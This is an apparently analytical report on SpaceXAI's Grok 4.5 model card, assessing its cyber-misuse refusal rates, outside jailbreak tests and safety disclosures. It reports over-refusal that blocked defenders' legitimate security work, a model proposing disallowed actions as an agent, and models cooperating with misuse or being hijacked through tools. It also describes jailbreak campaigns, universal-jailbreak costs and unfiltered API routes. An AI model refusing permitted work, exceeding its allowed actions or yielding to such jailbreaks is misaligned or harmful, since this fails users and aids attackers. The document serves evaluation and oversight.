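| Model | Harmful/dual-use compliance | Benign refusal | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% | July card |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% | July card |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% | July card |
| Grok 4.6 | 6.9% | 0.0% | Grok 4.6 card |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7% | 0.0% | Grok 4.6 card |

At a compliance rate of 7.8%, Grok 4.5 would carry out 78 of 1,000 requests like those in the test. GPT-5.5 would carry out 250, and Opus 4.8 would carry out 228.

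Grok 4.5 refused far more of the requests it was supposed to refuse than either rival did, and it refused no benign tasks. This is surprising because stricter safeguards usually block more legitimate work, and SpaceXAI advertised its own as non-intrusive. SpaceXAI may have become unusually good at telling harmful requests from benign ones, or the benign tasks may have been so obviously harmless that almost any model would accept them.

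SpaceXAI's results for Opus 4.8 point towards the second explanation. In the first version of the card, Opus 4.8 refused to reproduce any of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym but refused none of HackerBench's benign tasks. Reproducing a known flaw that already has a patch is ordinary defensive work. If the benign tasks had included much of this work, Opus 4.8 would presumably have refused some of them, unless SpaceXAI had different access to the model in the two tests. Grok 4.5's 0.0% refusal rate on the benign tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will accept the requests defenders most often complain are refused.

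### What the new label changes

The first card called the main measure "harmful compliance" and described HackerBench as a set of offensive tasks. In the revision, SpaceXAI renamed the measure "harmful/dual-use compliance" and explained that the requests the model should refuse include borderline and dual-use ones. All six numbers stayed the same, so SpaceXAI probably improved its description of the same test rather than running a new one.

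Under the old label, each of the 78 requests in the example above was a harmful request that the safeguards had failed to stop. The new label leaves open the possibility that some of them came from defenders who were entitled to help, and that some of the 922 refusals turned away legitimate users. HackerBench does not count these refusals as benign refusals, so a model can refuse every dual-use request without penalty.

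The change also complicates the claim about "clearly harmful" requests, since these are now only part of the set and SpaceXAI did not report them separately. The model carried out 78 of the 1,000 requests. If 500 of the 1,000 were clearly harmful and 500 were dual-use, it could have carried out anywhere from none to 15.6% of the clearly harmful ones, depending on how many of the 78 were dual-use. If only 100 were clearly harmful, it could have carried out up to 78% of them.

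The worst cases are unlikely because they would require the model to help openly malicious users more often than users whose purpose was unclear. The true rate for clearly harmful requests is probably below 7.8%. In that respect, the new label makes SpaceXAI's claim more plausible.

The comparison with rivals is harder to interpret, because SpaceXAI decided which dual-use requests a model should refuse and presumably trained Grok 4.5 to follow a similar policy. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clear abuse while remaining "maximally helpful" for legitimate defensive and educational work, so when GPT-5.5 helps with a dual-use request, it may be doing what OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.7% could reflect either weak safeguards or a deliberate choice to help more defenders. Readers would need separate rates for harmful and dual-use requests to tell which.

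SpaceXAI has not used the terms consistently. In the text of the Grok 4.6 card, it says the model complies with 6.9% of "dual-use requests", but the chart below that text still has the longer label.

### Why 7.8% of requests is not 7.8% of attackers

Someone who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt had an independent 7.8% chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer would be 56% after ten attempts (1 − 0.922¹⁰) and 91% after thirty.

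Repeated attempts aren't fully independent, though, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again for the same reason. In the extreme case, Grok 4.5 would carry out the same 78 requests every time and refuse the other 922, so repeating a request would achieve nothing. The truth is presumably somewhere between this and full independence, but SpaceXAI would have to publish results from repeated attempts to show where.

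The rate per request can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. An attack may require the model to help with several steps. If there were five steps and the model had an independent 7.8% chance of helping with each, the chance that it would help with all five on the first try would be about three in a million. A company that watches for repeated suspicious requests could also close the account before the user succeeded. The HackerBench results that SpaceXAI reports do not show the effect of such enforcement for any of the companies.

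### The jailbreak and general refusal figures

In SpaceXAI's broader tests, Grok 4.5 complied with 1.1% of harmful requests when tested for general refusals and 0.73% when tested with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. SpaceXAI did not report separate figures for cyber requests, so these results add little to the evidence from HackerBench.

The general test uses requests in six languages, with intent that ranges from clear to well hidden, and a separate model judges the answers. SpaceXAI describes the prompts in this part of the card as typical of consumer chat, but it had not yet added Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps when it published the card. People were using the model mostly in coding tools and through the API, where a harmful request might come with a codebase and a command line.

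Older cards covered use as an agent better. The Grok 4 card included a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents, with and without jailbreaks. It also included AgentDojo, which tests whether hostile content in an agent's tools can divert the agent from the user's task, for example into stealing data. SpaceXAI reported neither test for Grok 4.5, even though it sold the model primarily as an agent.

Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of requests in the jailbreak test, in which SpaceXAI tried to defeat its safeguards. That is a smaller share than in the general test and less than a tenth of the share on HackerBench. Jailbreaks should not make a model comply less often, so the jailbreak test must have used different underlying requests, perhaps more blatantly harmful ones. The 0.73% therefore does not measure how often jailbreaks succeed on the requests in HackerBench.

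A low average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. If SpaceXAI tried 100 jailbreaks equally often, and one worked 73% of the time while the others never worked, the average would be 0.73%. But an attacker who knew about that one jailbreak would usually succeed. A breakdown by technique, even without naming the techniques, would show whether Grok 4.5 has this problem.

Results also vary a lot between tests. The Grok 4.6 card reports a compliance rate of 1.5% for Grok 4.5 on StrongREJECT, another test of resistance to jailbreaks. That is twice its rate on SpaceXAI's own test. Grok 4.6 did much better than Grok 4.5 on the company's test, at 0.04%, but worse on StrongREJECT, at 3.9%. With Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI also began reporting a separate result for long jailbreak attempts, but left the entry for Grok 4.5 blank.

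Grok 4.5's safeguards appear to be loosest for cyber requests. In SpaceXAI's separate tests of dangerous requests about weapons, the model failed to refuse 2.1% of those about biology and 3.3% of those about chemistry. Its rate of failing to refuse on HackerBench is more than twice as high as either, though this may be largely because HackerBench includes dual-use requests.

### What SpaceXAI left out

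If the 7.8% is right, "the large majority" is a fair description. SpaceXAI did not publish enough for anyone else to check the number.

SpaceXAI did not say how many requests HackerBench contains. If each model answered every request once, the set would need at least 180 requests to produce rounded rates of 7.8%, 25.0% and 22.8%. With 180 requests, the models would have carried out 14, 45 and 41 respectively. The standard error of Grok 4.5's rate would then be two percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 12%. Its 15-point advantage over Opus 4.8 would be about four times the standard error of the gap, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. If SpaceXAI averaged several runs, however, the set could be much smaller and the uncertainty larger.

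The benign refusal rates are less informative. GPT-5.5's 1.1% could be a single refusal in 90 tasks, so one task could account for the whole difference between GPT-5.5 and the other models. If Grok 4.5 was given 90 benign tasks and refused none, its true refusal rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 3%.

The grading method matters more than the sample size, and SpaceXAI did not explain what counts as compliance. A model might give general advice without doing the task, start the task and then stop, or make a full attempt and fail. A strict grader could count all of these as compliance and a lenient one could count none, and that difference might easily move the compliance rate by several points. SpaceXAI used a separate model as the judge in its general refusal test but did not say whether it did the same for HackerBench.

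SpaceXAI has good reasons not to publish the full set, since other developers could train on it and some of the requests might help attackers. But it could still have described, in general terms, two or three dual-use requests that it thinks a model should refuse, to show where it draws the line.

Nobody outside the company has reported repeating the test either. SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and it says they corroborated its findings on the model's cyber capabilities, which are separate from its safeguards. The closest to an independent check on Grok 4.5's safeguards is FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranked them the weakest among those of the four models it tested. The areas covered included cyber misuse.

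### The case for light safeguards

SpaceXAI's preference for light safeguards is reasonable in principle. Most people who ask a coding model about security are probably not criminals, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many legitimate users. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 security requests come from attackers. A safeguard that refuses 1% of the legitimate requests would block 99, about as many as the attackers sent.

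Defenders do run into this problem. In April, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had begun blocking vulnerability analysis and exploit development that it had allowed days earlier. One researcher, Tim Becker, tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. OpenAI also acknowledges that while it adjusts its safeguards, they may affect developers and security professionals.

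SpaceXAI's promise never to switch users silently to a weaker model also has practical value. OpenAI says it may send suspicious prompts to less capable models. If an engineer asked a model to check code before release, and a weaker model did the work without the engineer's knowledge and found nothing wrong, the result would be falsely reassuring. After an open refusal, the engineer would at least know to use something else.

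Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues more broadly that strict safeguards mainly slow down the people they are supposed to protect. In its account, attackers can avoid the safeguards on Western companies' models by choosing less restricted ones such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, while defenders often have to use commercial services that refuse to help them analyse attacks. Talos is the security research arm of Cisco, which sells products to defenders, but its argument does not depend on that.

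How far the argument applies to Grok 4.5 depends on how much better it is at hacking than the unrestricted alternatives. Its refusals achieve little if the alternatives are equally good, but if Grok 4.5 is clearly better, its safeguards block help that attackers could not easily get elsewhere, and loosening them would make it the model that attackers choose. SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.5 with GLM-5.2, which has downloadable weights, on several coding tests, but included no such model in its CyberGym or HackerBench comparisons.

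The two kinds of mistake also differ in the harm they can do. A defender who is refused may lose an hour or have to use another tool, while an attacker who gets help may break into a company's network. Refusals do more harm when a defender is responding to an attack in progress. A sensible policy would therefore be strict about requests where the potential damage is high and few defenders need help, and more relaxed about routine work such as reproducing a known crash. SpaceXAI may already follow such a policy, but customers can't tell from a single compliance rate that covers harmful, borderline and dual-use requests.

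## Tests of Grok 4.5 by outsiders

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, published the first figures on Grok 4.5's hacking ability on 9 July, the day after launch and five days before the date on SpaceXAI's model card. Later that month FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a test of the safeguards. The two sets of results broadly support SpaceXAI's claims about the model's ability and its usefulness for legitimate security work, but FAR.AI's results are very hard to reconcile with SpaceXAI's claim that the safeguards hold up under attack.

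### XBOW's test of ability and cost

XBOW's agents attack customers' software to look for vulnerabilities, and the company tests new models to decide which to use for each job. XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) lists Grok 4.5 among the models the company tested between January and July, along with GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 and Muse Spark 1.1.

XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* reports the share of vulnerabilities in the company's own benchmark that each model solved. It does not describe the vulnerabilities or define "solved", but it presents the results as a measure of offensive performance, so the agent presumably had to exploit each flaw.

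Grok 4.5 eventually solved about 93% of the tasks. With the same number of steps allowed for every model, it finished slightly ahead of Mythos and GPT-5.5, although both did better in short runs. Grok 4.5 stood out more when XBOW compared the models by cost. It had solved about 75% at around $1, against 65% for the nearest rivals, and approached 90% at a few dollars. It led from roughly $1 to $10. Below that range GLM-5.2 was better value, and above it GPT-5.5 ended slightly higher.

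If those budgets apply to each vulnerability, which XBOW did not specify, spending $1 on each of 100 vulnerabilities would solve 75 with Grok 4.5, at $1.33 per success, and 65 with the nearest rival, at $1.54. Raising the budget to $3 would solve about 15 more for up to $200 extra, or about $13 per additional success.

Attackers and defenders would use those prices differently. A criminal who needs a way into any one of many companies can take the cheap successes and move on to the next target. A defender has to pay for the expensive ones too, because one missed flaw may be enough for an intruder, and has to pay again whenever the software changes. A cheaper model helps both, but the attacker benefits more from the first dollar spent.

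XBOW attributed Grok 4.5's advantage mainly to its price. When XBOW compared the models by tokens used instead of dollars spent, Grok 4.5's results were close to GPT-5.5's. This gives little support, at least for security work, to SpaceXAI's claim that the model has the highest token efficiency in its class. The advantage could also disappear if SpaceXAI raised its prices, even if the model stayed the same. Doubling them would bring the cost of reaching 75% to about $2.

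### How far to trust the 93%

XBOW has less reason than SpaceXAI to exaggerate how good Grok 4.5 is, since it can build its product on whichever model works best. But it sells offensive security testing, so a post about how powerful and affordable the underlying models have become is also good publicity for the company.

The bigger problem is that XBOW gave no error ranges and did not say how many vulnerabilities the benchmark contains. With 100 vulnerabilities, Grok 4.5's ten-point lead at a $1 budget would have a standard error of about 6.4 points, so luck could plausibly explain it, while with 400 the standard error would be 3.2 points and the lead would be fairly convincing. Grok 4.5 stayed ahead at budgets up to $10, but this adds less evidence than it seems to, because a vulnerability solved for $1 also counts as solved at every higher budget.

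A score of 93% also leaves little room to separate the best models. If all of them can do most of the tasks, a near-tie with Mythos is weak evidence of how Grok 4.5 compares on the hardest work. Security researchers had already made this complaint about public benchmarks. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), published the day before Grok 4.5's launch, David Slater of the security company Armadin said that testers were measuring only "the most bare bones fundamentals" and were far from knowing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

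XBOW did not mention refusals either. Refusals could explain at most the 7% of vulnerabilities that Grok 4.5 never solved, so they cannot have been much of an obstacle. Unless XBOW had special access, this is better evidence than HackerBench's benign tasks that SpaceXAI is keeping its promise not to hinder security professionals. It also shows how much the model's willingness to help depends on what it considers legitimate. Grok 4.5 refused 92% of the harmful and dual-use hacking requests in SpaceXAI's own test, yet it did nearly everything that XBOW's agents needed.

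XBOW later studied how Grok 4.5 behaves during such work. In *Grok 4.5 Is Powerful. The System Around It Makes It Safe*, Ziegler and Knorps reported that it proposed disallowed actions at least as often as several other models but usually accepted correction.

### No government test

Neither the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) nor the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) appears to have published a test of Grok 4.5. No university group seems to have published a test of its hacking ability either.

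The two institutes can assess a new model quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. It covers two skills that CyberGym leaves out. The first is turning a flaw into a full attack. The institutes tested this on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. The second is attacking a company network. The institutes tested this with the same 32-step simulation that AISI had used on OpenAI's models, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

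According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview finished the same attack in three of ten runs, one more than GPT-5.5. If Grok 4.5 matches those two models, as XBOW's results suggest, it should sometimes finish the attack too, but nobody has published an attempt.

These results bear on the argument that safeguards achieve little because attackers can download an unrestricted model instead. For anyone willing to spend a dollar or more per target, Grok 4.5 seems clearly better than GLM-5.2, which was at least ten points behind it at $1 in XBOW's test. Grok 4.5 is harder to compare with Kimi K3, because XBOW published its comparison a week before Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in both government tests, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Safeguards on Grok 4.5 could therefore make a difference when it was released,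 though perhaps less of one by the end of July, when Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights.

### FAR.AI's test of the safeguards

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested whether those safeguards work. They ran Grok 4.5 at high reasoning effort through SpaceXAI's API in the week of 13 July. SpaceXAI's card is dated the same week.

The researchers wrote 360 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. The 72 cyber requests covered subjects such as malware, network intrusion and stolen credentials. Half of them asked for technical details with little or no legitimate use, and two outside specialists rated each of these. The other half were less technical but openly harmful. When asked to classify the 72 requests, Grok 4.5 labelled every one harmful.

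The testers first sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, and counted the safeguards as having failed if any of the ten answers gave real help. They also recorded how often the API rejected a request before it reached the model. Finally, they estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

| Model | Cyber requests answered without a jailbreak | Cyber requests blocked by the API | Estimated cost of a universal cyber jailbreak |
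|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 3 of 72 | 0% | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 72 | 0% | $581 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 72 | 87.5% | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 72 | 100% | more than $14,200 |

The first column supports SpaceXAI's statement that Grok 4.5 refuses the large majority of clearly harmful cyber requests. It also suggests that repeating a request rarely changes the outcome. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the HackerBench rate of 7.8%, Grok 4.5 would have complied with about 40 of the 72 requests within ten tries each, rather than the actual three. Some of the difference must come from the requests themselves, since HackerBench includes dual-use requests, which Timm and colleagues tried to exclude.

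The second column concerns the cyber input filters that SpaceXAI said Grok 4.5 might have. No such filter blocked any of FAR.AI's cyber requests to the API that week. SpaceXAI's filters for other subjects were working, since the API rejected more than 80% of the biology requests and 39% of the chemistry ones. A cyber filter could have been running in Grok Build or Cursor, or could have flagged requests without rejecting them. But on the API, the most direct route to the model, refusal training seems to have been the only thing that could stop the model from answering cyber requests.

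### What happened under attack

Timm and colleagues then tried 1,500 jailbreaks, built mostly from publicly known techniques. A program combined the techniques at random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. The team left out adaptive methods, which adjust to the model's answers and are more expensive and often more powerful.

Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the tester's 500 were universal in at least one of the five areas. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 18 and 231. None of the 1,500 jailbreaks was universal in any area against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the two models the researchers had tested two weeks earlier, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

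Biology was the only area in which no jailbreak was universal against Grok 4.5, even though the tester's set included ten that had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI's filter also blocked most requests in that area, so a comparable filter for cyber requests might well have helped. But filtering is not the only effective defence, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks in areas where its API blocked almost nothing.

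Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak under every set of assumptions the researchers tried, but the dollar figures are less certain than the ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, apparently by dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. The $206 in the table includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and allows for near-duplicates. An attacker who skipped the quick first screening would spend $954. All three figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting an attacker's actual costs.

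SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" under jailbreaks, complying with only 0.73% of the requests it should refuse. Each of the tester's 385 universal jailbreaks succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in some area. Even if all 500 jailbreaks had failed on everything else, their average success rate across the 360 requests would be 11.6%, about 16 times SpaceXAI's figure. The random combinations alone would average at least 0.9%, which is also higher. The difference therefore can't be explained only by SpaceXAI's average hiding a few jailbreaks that nearly always work.

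SpaceXAI must therefore have used less effective jailbreaks, requests that the model refuses more readily, or safeguards that were not active on the API that week. Less effective jailbreaks would be surprising, since SpaceXAI said its set included state-of-the-art attacks and FAR.AI deliberately used accessible ones. SpaceXAI published neither its jailbreaks nor its requests, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. FAR.AI's result is the better guide to how much protection the API offered in July, because FAR.AI's method is public and it treated every company's model in nearly the same way.

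Its grading also looks sound for cyber requests. Three automated checks had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. When people reviewed a sample of answers, mostly from older models, they found that the checks had flagged none of the 92 harmless cyber answers and missed 5 of the 44 harmful ones. The researchers did not test whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They also tested the model only in chat, where it can explain an attack but not carry one out. XBOW showed that Grok 4.5 can carry out attacks as an agent, but nobody has published a test of whether a jailbroken Grok 4.5 agent would do so for someone with openly criminal aims.

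A second outside ranking found a similar result, though it covers safeguards in general and comes from a security vendor. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) gives Grok 4.5 the lowest security score on its leaderboard, 45.20, compared with 98.01 for Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.3 had scored 70.28, so by this measure SpaceXAI's most capable model so far was much easier to attack than the one before it.

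## How the disclosure compares with other model cards

SpaceXAI used a much larger test of hacking ability for Grok 4.5 than for its earlier models, and it tested its cyber safeguards separately for the first time. But it did not explain how it judged the risk, which it had done briefly for Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.20. OpenAI published a wider range of tests in the same months and named the outside testers who ran some of them.

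### The missing card for Grok 4

xAI, as the company then called itself, released Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI sets AI benchmark records with new reasoning-optimized Grok 4* (2025). It published no model card at the time. Eight days later Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such cards an industry standard and contrasted the omission with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. Nolan also pointed to the safety commitments that xAI had made in Seoul, and reported that the company did not answer questions.

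Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, responded to the criticism by saying that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The 20 August model card supports his claim with results for hacking, biology, chemistry and persuasion, though it does not give the test dates. But the critics had complained that xAI published no results, and users had the model for six weeks before they could read any.

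For the Grok 4 model card, xAI ran two cyber tests with the safeguards off. Grok 4 scored 79% on WMDP-Cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering. Working as an agent without hints, it also solved 43% of CyBench's 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Outside testers, whom xAI did not name, found that the model was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a full attack. xAI concluded that its refusal policy was enough to protect against cyber misuse, but it added filters for biology and chemistry.

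That was a real argument about risk, because it relied on a claim that could stop being true. By July 2026 the claim was probably no longer true of the best models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could sometimes finish AISI's simulated network attack, and XBOW's results put Grok 4.5 close to both. SpaceXAI therefore needed either a new reason to rely on refusals or a stronger defence. It gave no new reason in the Grok 4.5 card, and FAR.AI found no filter blocking cyber requests on the API that month.

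### The Grok cards side by side

All the ability scores below come from tests without the standard safeguards.

| Model | Released | Card dated | Cyber ability | Stated cyber risk level | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | CyBench 43%, WMDP-Cyber 79% | Below a human professional | Unnamed, tested ability |
| Grok 4.1 | By 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | CyBench 39%, WMDP-Cyber 84% | Well below human experts | None mentioned |
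| Grok 4.20 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | CyBench 53%, WMDP-Cyber 91% | Not beyond the best existing models | Unnamed, tested refusals |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July, revised 20 July | CyberGym 80.4% | None | None mentioned |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August, revised 17 August | CyberGym 79.7%, CVE-Bench 39.8%, SecureCodeReview 58.7%, WMDP-Cyber 90.1% | None in the cyber section | Unnamed, tested ability |
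| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Launch post only | No score in the post | None in the post | None mentioned in the post |

SpaceXAI had good reason to replace CyBench with CyberGym, which is far larger. CyBench has only 40 challenges, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about eight points, and the rise from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 is weak evidence of improvement. But SpaceXAI published no CyBench score for Grok 4.5 and no CyberGym score for any earlier model, so readers could not check its statement that the new model had "enhanced" cyber capabilities.

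WMDP-Cyber is the only cyber test that allows comparison between the older and newer model cards, and SpaceXAI did not publish Grok 4.5's score on it until the Grok 4.6 card in August. Grok 4.5 scored 83.2%, about eight points below Grok 4.20. The lower score doesn't mean Grok 4.5 is worse at hacking, because a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well a model works through a large codebase, which SpaceXAI and Cursor had trained it to do. Still, a reader who saw only these scores would have concluded that the model's cyber ability had fallen.

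The Grok 4.5 card does some things well. SpaceXAI continued to publish ability scores without safeguards, which a company worried about its image might hide. With HackerBench, it also gave customers its first refusal rate specifically for cyber requests, along with a rate for mistaken refusals and results for two rivals. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has only a general refusal rate for text requests, which combines hacking with other crimes.

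### SpaceXAI's framework and its view of cyber risk

AI companies use safety frameworks to set out which severe risks they will watch for, what level of capability would concern them and how they will respond. xAI called its own the Risk Management Framework in 2025 and later the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. When xAI applied it to Grok 4, it considered two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Hacking is relevant to both because criminals could use a capable model to attack a network, and a model trying to copy itself out of the company's control would have to break into systems.

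xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) applies the framework to cybersecurity explicitly. It describes how a model could help attackers to find targets, exploit vulnerabilities or create new malware, perhaps without human supervision. The assessment that follows is very short. xAI ran CyBench, found that Grok 4.20 did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities", and therefore did not believe that the model substantially increased cyber risk.

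This makes some sense, since another model adds little to what attackers can do if they can already use an equally good one. But the strongest models are often the hardest to misuse. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's API blocked most of FAR.AI's harmful cyber requests. A model that only matches these could still give criminals much more help than they had before if it is cheap and easy to jailbreak.

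xAI had also changed what it was comparing its models with. Its cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 compared them with human professionals, who do not become much better at hacking from one model release to the next. The Grok 4.20 card compared that model with its rivals, which do. Every company could pass such a test while the whole field became more dangerous, as long as somebody else was slightly ahead.

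The same argument, that a model does not exceed the frontier, would have held for only one version of the Grok 4.5 card. In the 14 July version, Grok 4.5 had the highest CyberGym score, so it would have appeared to exceed the frontier and needed a different defence. In the revision it ranked third, so the argument would have worked, although only the list of competing models had changed.

SpaceXAI did not use this argument for Grok 4.5 or mention the framework. It called its biology and chemistry tests "safety-threshold evaluations" and judged the model's knowledge "sub-threshold", but did not give the threshold. It also described a low dishonesty score as a "release indicator". The cyber results have no comparable role in the card. SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, but did not say whether any score would have led it to delay the release or add safeguards.

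### What a threshold would add

If SpaceXAI had promised to put a cyber filter on every route to any model that could complete a professional-level network attack in at least one of ten attempts, readers could have asked whether the company had run the attack, how often the model had succeeded and whether the filter was in place. They could also have judged whether one in ten was a sensible limit. Without such a commitment, a company can decide what a score means after seeing it and use it to justify almost any decision.

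A threshold can also be useful before a model crosses it. If a company reports that one model is far below the threshold and the next is just below it, customers and governments have some warning. CyberGym scores can't provide that warning by themselves. A rise from 80% to 85% might mean that a model can now carry out new attacks, or only that it has become better at a benchmark with some faulty tasks.

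Thresholds have weaknesses too. A company can set one too high or raise it when a model gets close, and a single benchmark score would make a poor threshold. Citing a framework also does not guarantee a thorough assessment, as Grok 4.20's card shows by basing its discussion of cyber risk on one small test. SpaceXAI published better data about Grok 4.5 than about Grok 4.20, but explained even less about what the data meant for its decision.

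### Tests that SpaceXAI dropped

The Grok 4.5 card leaves out two tests that the older cards reported. AgentHarm tests how a model handles openly malicious agent tasks, and AgentDojo tests whether an agent can be hijacked through its tools. SpaceXAI stopped reporting both immediately after its results on them got much worse.

| Model | Malicious tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | Successful takeovers (AgentDojo) |
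|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 14% | 2% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 14% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30% | 33% |

The company may have had an innocent reason for dropping them, such as plans for better replacements. The test conditions may also have differed between cards, since xAI relied heavily on system prompt instructions to get Grok 4's low rates. But an agent that hidden instructions could hijack a third of the time had a serious problem, and customers needed to know whether Grok 4.5 still had it. xAI also found that Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 32% of its audit scenarios when a system prompt encouraged it, twice the rate for Grok 4.

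SpaceXAI has also become less specific about what it wants its models to refuse. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists twelve categories covered by its general refusal test, including breaking into computer systems, disrupting critical digital infrastructure, and launching attacks such as ransomware. SpaceXAI published no such list for HackerBench, which has many more borderline requests.

The older cards help explain why Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of harmful requests in the jailbreak test, fewer than in the plain refusal test. Grok 4.1 Thinking showed the same pattern, with 2% in the jailbreak test and 7% in the refusal test. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI wrote that its jailbreak test measured whether an attack made the model answer requests "it previously would have refused". Such a test leaves out requests the model answers without a jailbreak, so it can easily produce the lower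 figure. If SpaceXAI kept this design for Grok 4.5, the 0.73% measures only the additional compliance that jailbreaks cause. That still would not explain why FAR.AI's jailbreaks worked so much better than SpaceXAI's.

The company's cards had errors before Grok 4.5. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that it had tested earlier models on only the English requests in a set meant to cover six languages. It disclosed the mistake in the card and warned readers not to compare the new results with the old ones. SpaceXAI put a new date on its revised Grok 4.5 card but did not list the corrections, so readers had to compare two long documents to learn that Opus 4.8's score had risen from zero to 78.1%.

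### What the Grok 4.6 card added and corrected

SpaceXAI's next model card, for Grok 4.6, was better in several ways. It has a changelog and is dated 12 August, the day Grok 4.6 went on the EU market according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The summary describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, and many of the card's results cover both models.

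xAI added CVE-Bench, in which an agent has to exploit publicly catalogued flaws in web applications. Grok 4.5 scored 35.2% and Grok 4.6 scored 39.8%. This partly fills two gaps in the July card, which had no test of web flaws and no public test that required more than a crash. The results also suggest that Grok 4.5 was far from mastering this kind of attack, at least in SpaceXAI's set-up, despite its high score on CyberGym.

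The other addition, an internal test called SecureCodeReview, is relevant to SpaceXAI's claim that its models mainly help defenders, because the agent has to fix the security problems in a realistic codebase without introducing new ones. Grok 4.5 scored 49.4%, the lowest of the four models listed, while GPT-5.5 led with 64.1%. Grok 4.5 was much closer to GPT-5.5 at triggering flaws, trailing it by less than three points on CyberGym.

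That is the only direct evidence about repair that SpaceXAI has published for Grok 4.5, and it makes the company's claim look more like a hope than a finding. It does not disprove the claim, because even a mediocre repair tool may help defenders more than attackers. SpaceXAI has a better case that Grok 4.6's gains were mostly defensive, because the model's score rose 9.3 points on SecureCodeReview, compared with 4.6 on CVE-Bench and 0.7 on CyberGym.

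The card also changes the July results. It lowers Grok 4.5's CyberGym score from 80.4% to 79.0%, or about 21 fewer flaws if SpaceXAI ran the full benchmark. It raises GPT-5.5's score from 73.7% to 81.8%, the figure OpenAI had published. With both changes, Grok 4.5 falls behind GPT-5.5 and leads Opus 4.8 by less than a point. SpaceXAI did not explain either change. It may have run Grok 4.5 again in Grok Build, the harness it used for Grok 4.6. The new comparison omits Mythos 5, which had the highest score in the July revision.

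SpaceXAI's changelog covers only the edits of 17 August. It lists a correction to HackerBench but not the old figures or the cause of the error. Elsewhere in the card, the DeepSearchQA scores for Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 are back to 85.3% and 84.8%, so someone almost certainly pasted the wrong numbers into the July revision.

Outside evaluators agreed with SpaceXAI's findings on Grok 4.6, which also gives the July result some indirect support because the two models are closely related and have similar CyberGym scores. That support would be stronger if SpaceXAI had named the evaluators or described what they did. The company credits outside organisations by name for most of its coding and office results but doesn't name its cyber testers, although some of them may have asked for anonymity.

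SpaceXAI brought the framework back in this card but applied it by name only to biology and chemistry. The WMDP-Cyber result appears in the biology and chemistry section, so readers might assume that the statement about scoring below the framework's thresholds also covers cyber knowledge. SpaceXAI attached no threshold to CyberGym, CVE-Bench or HackerBench.

### Grok 4.7 and the end of a promise

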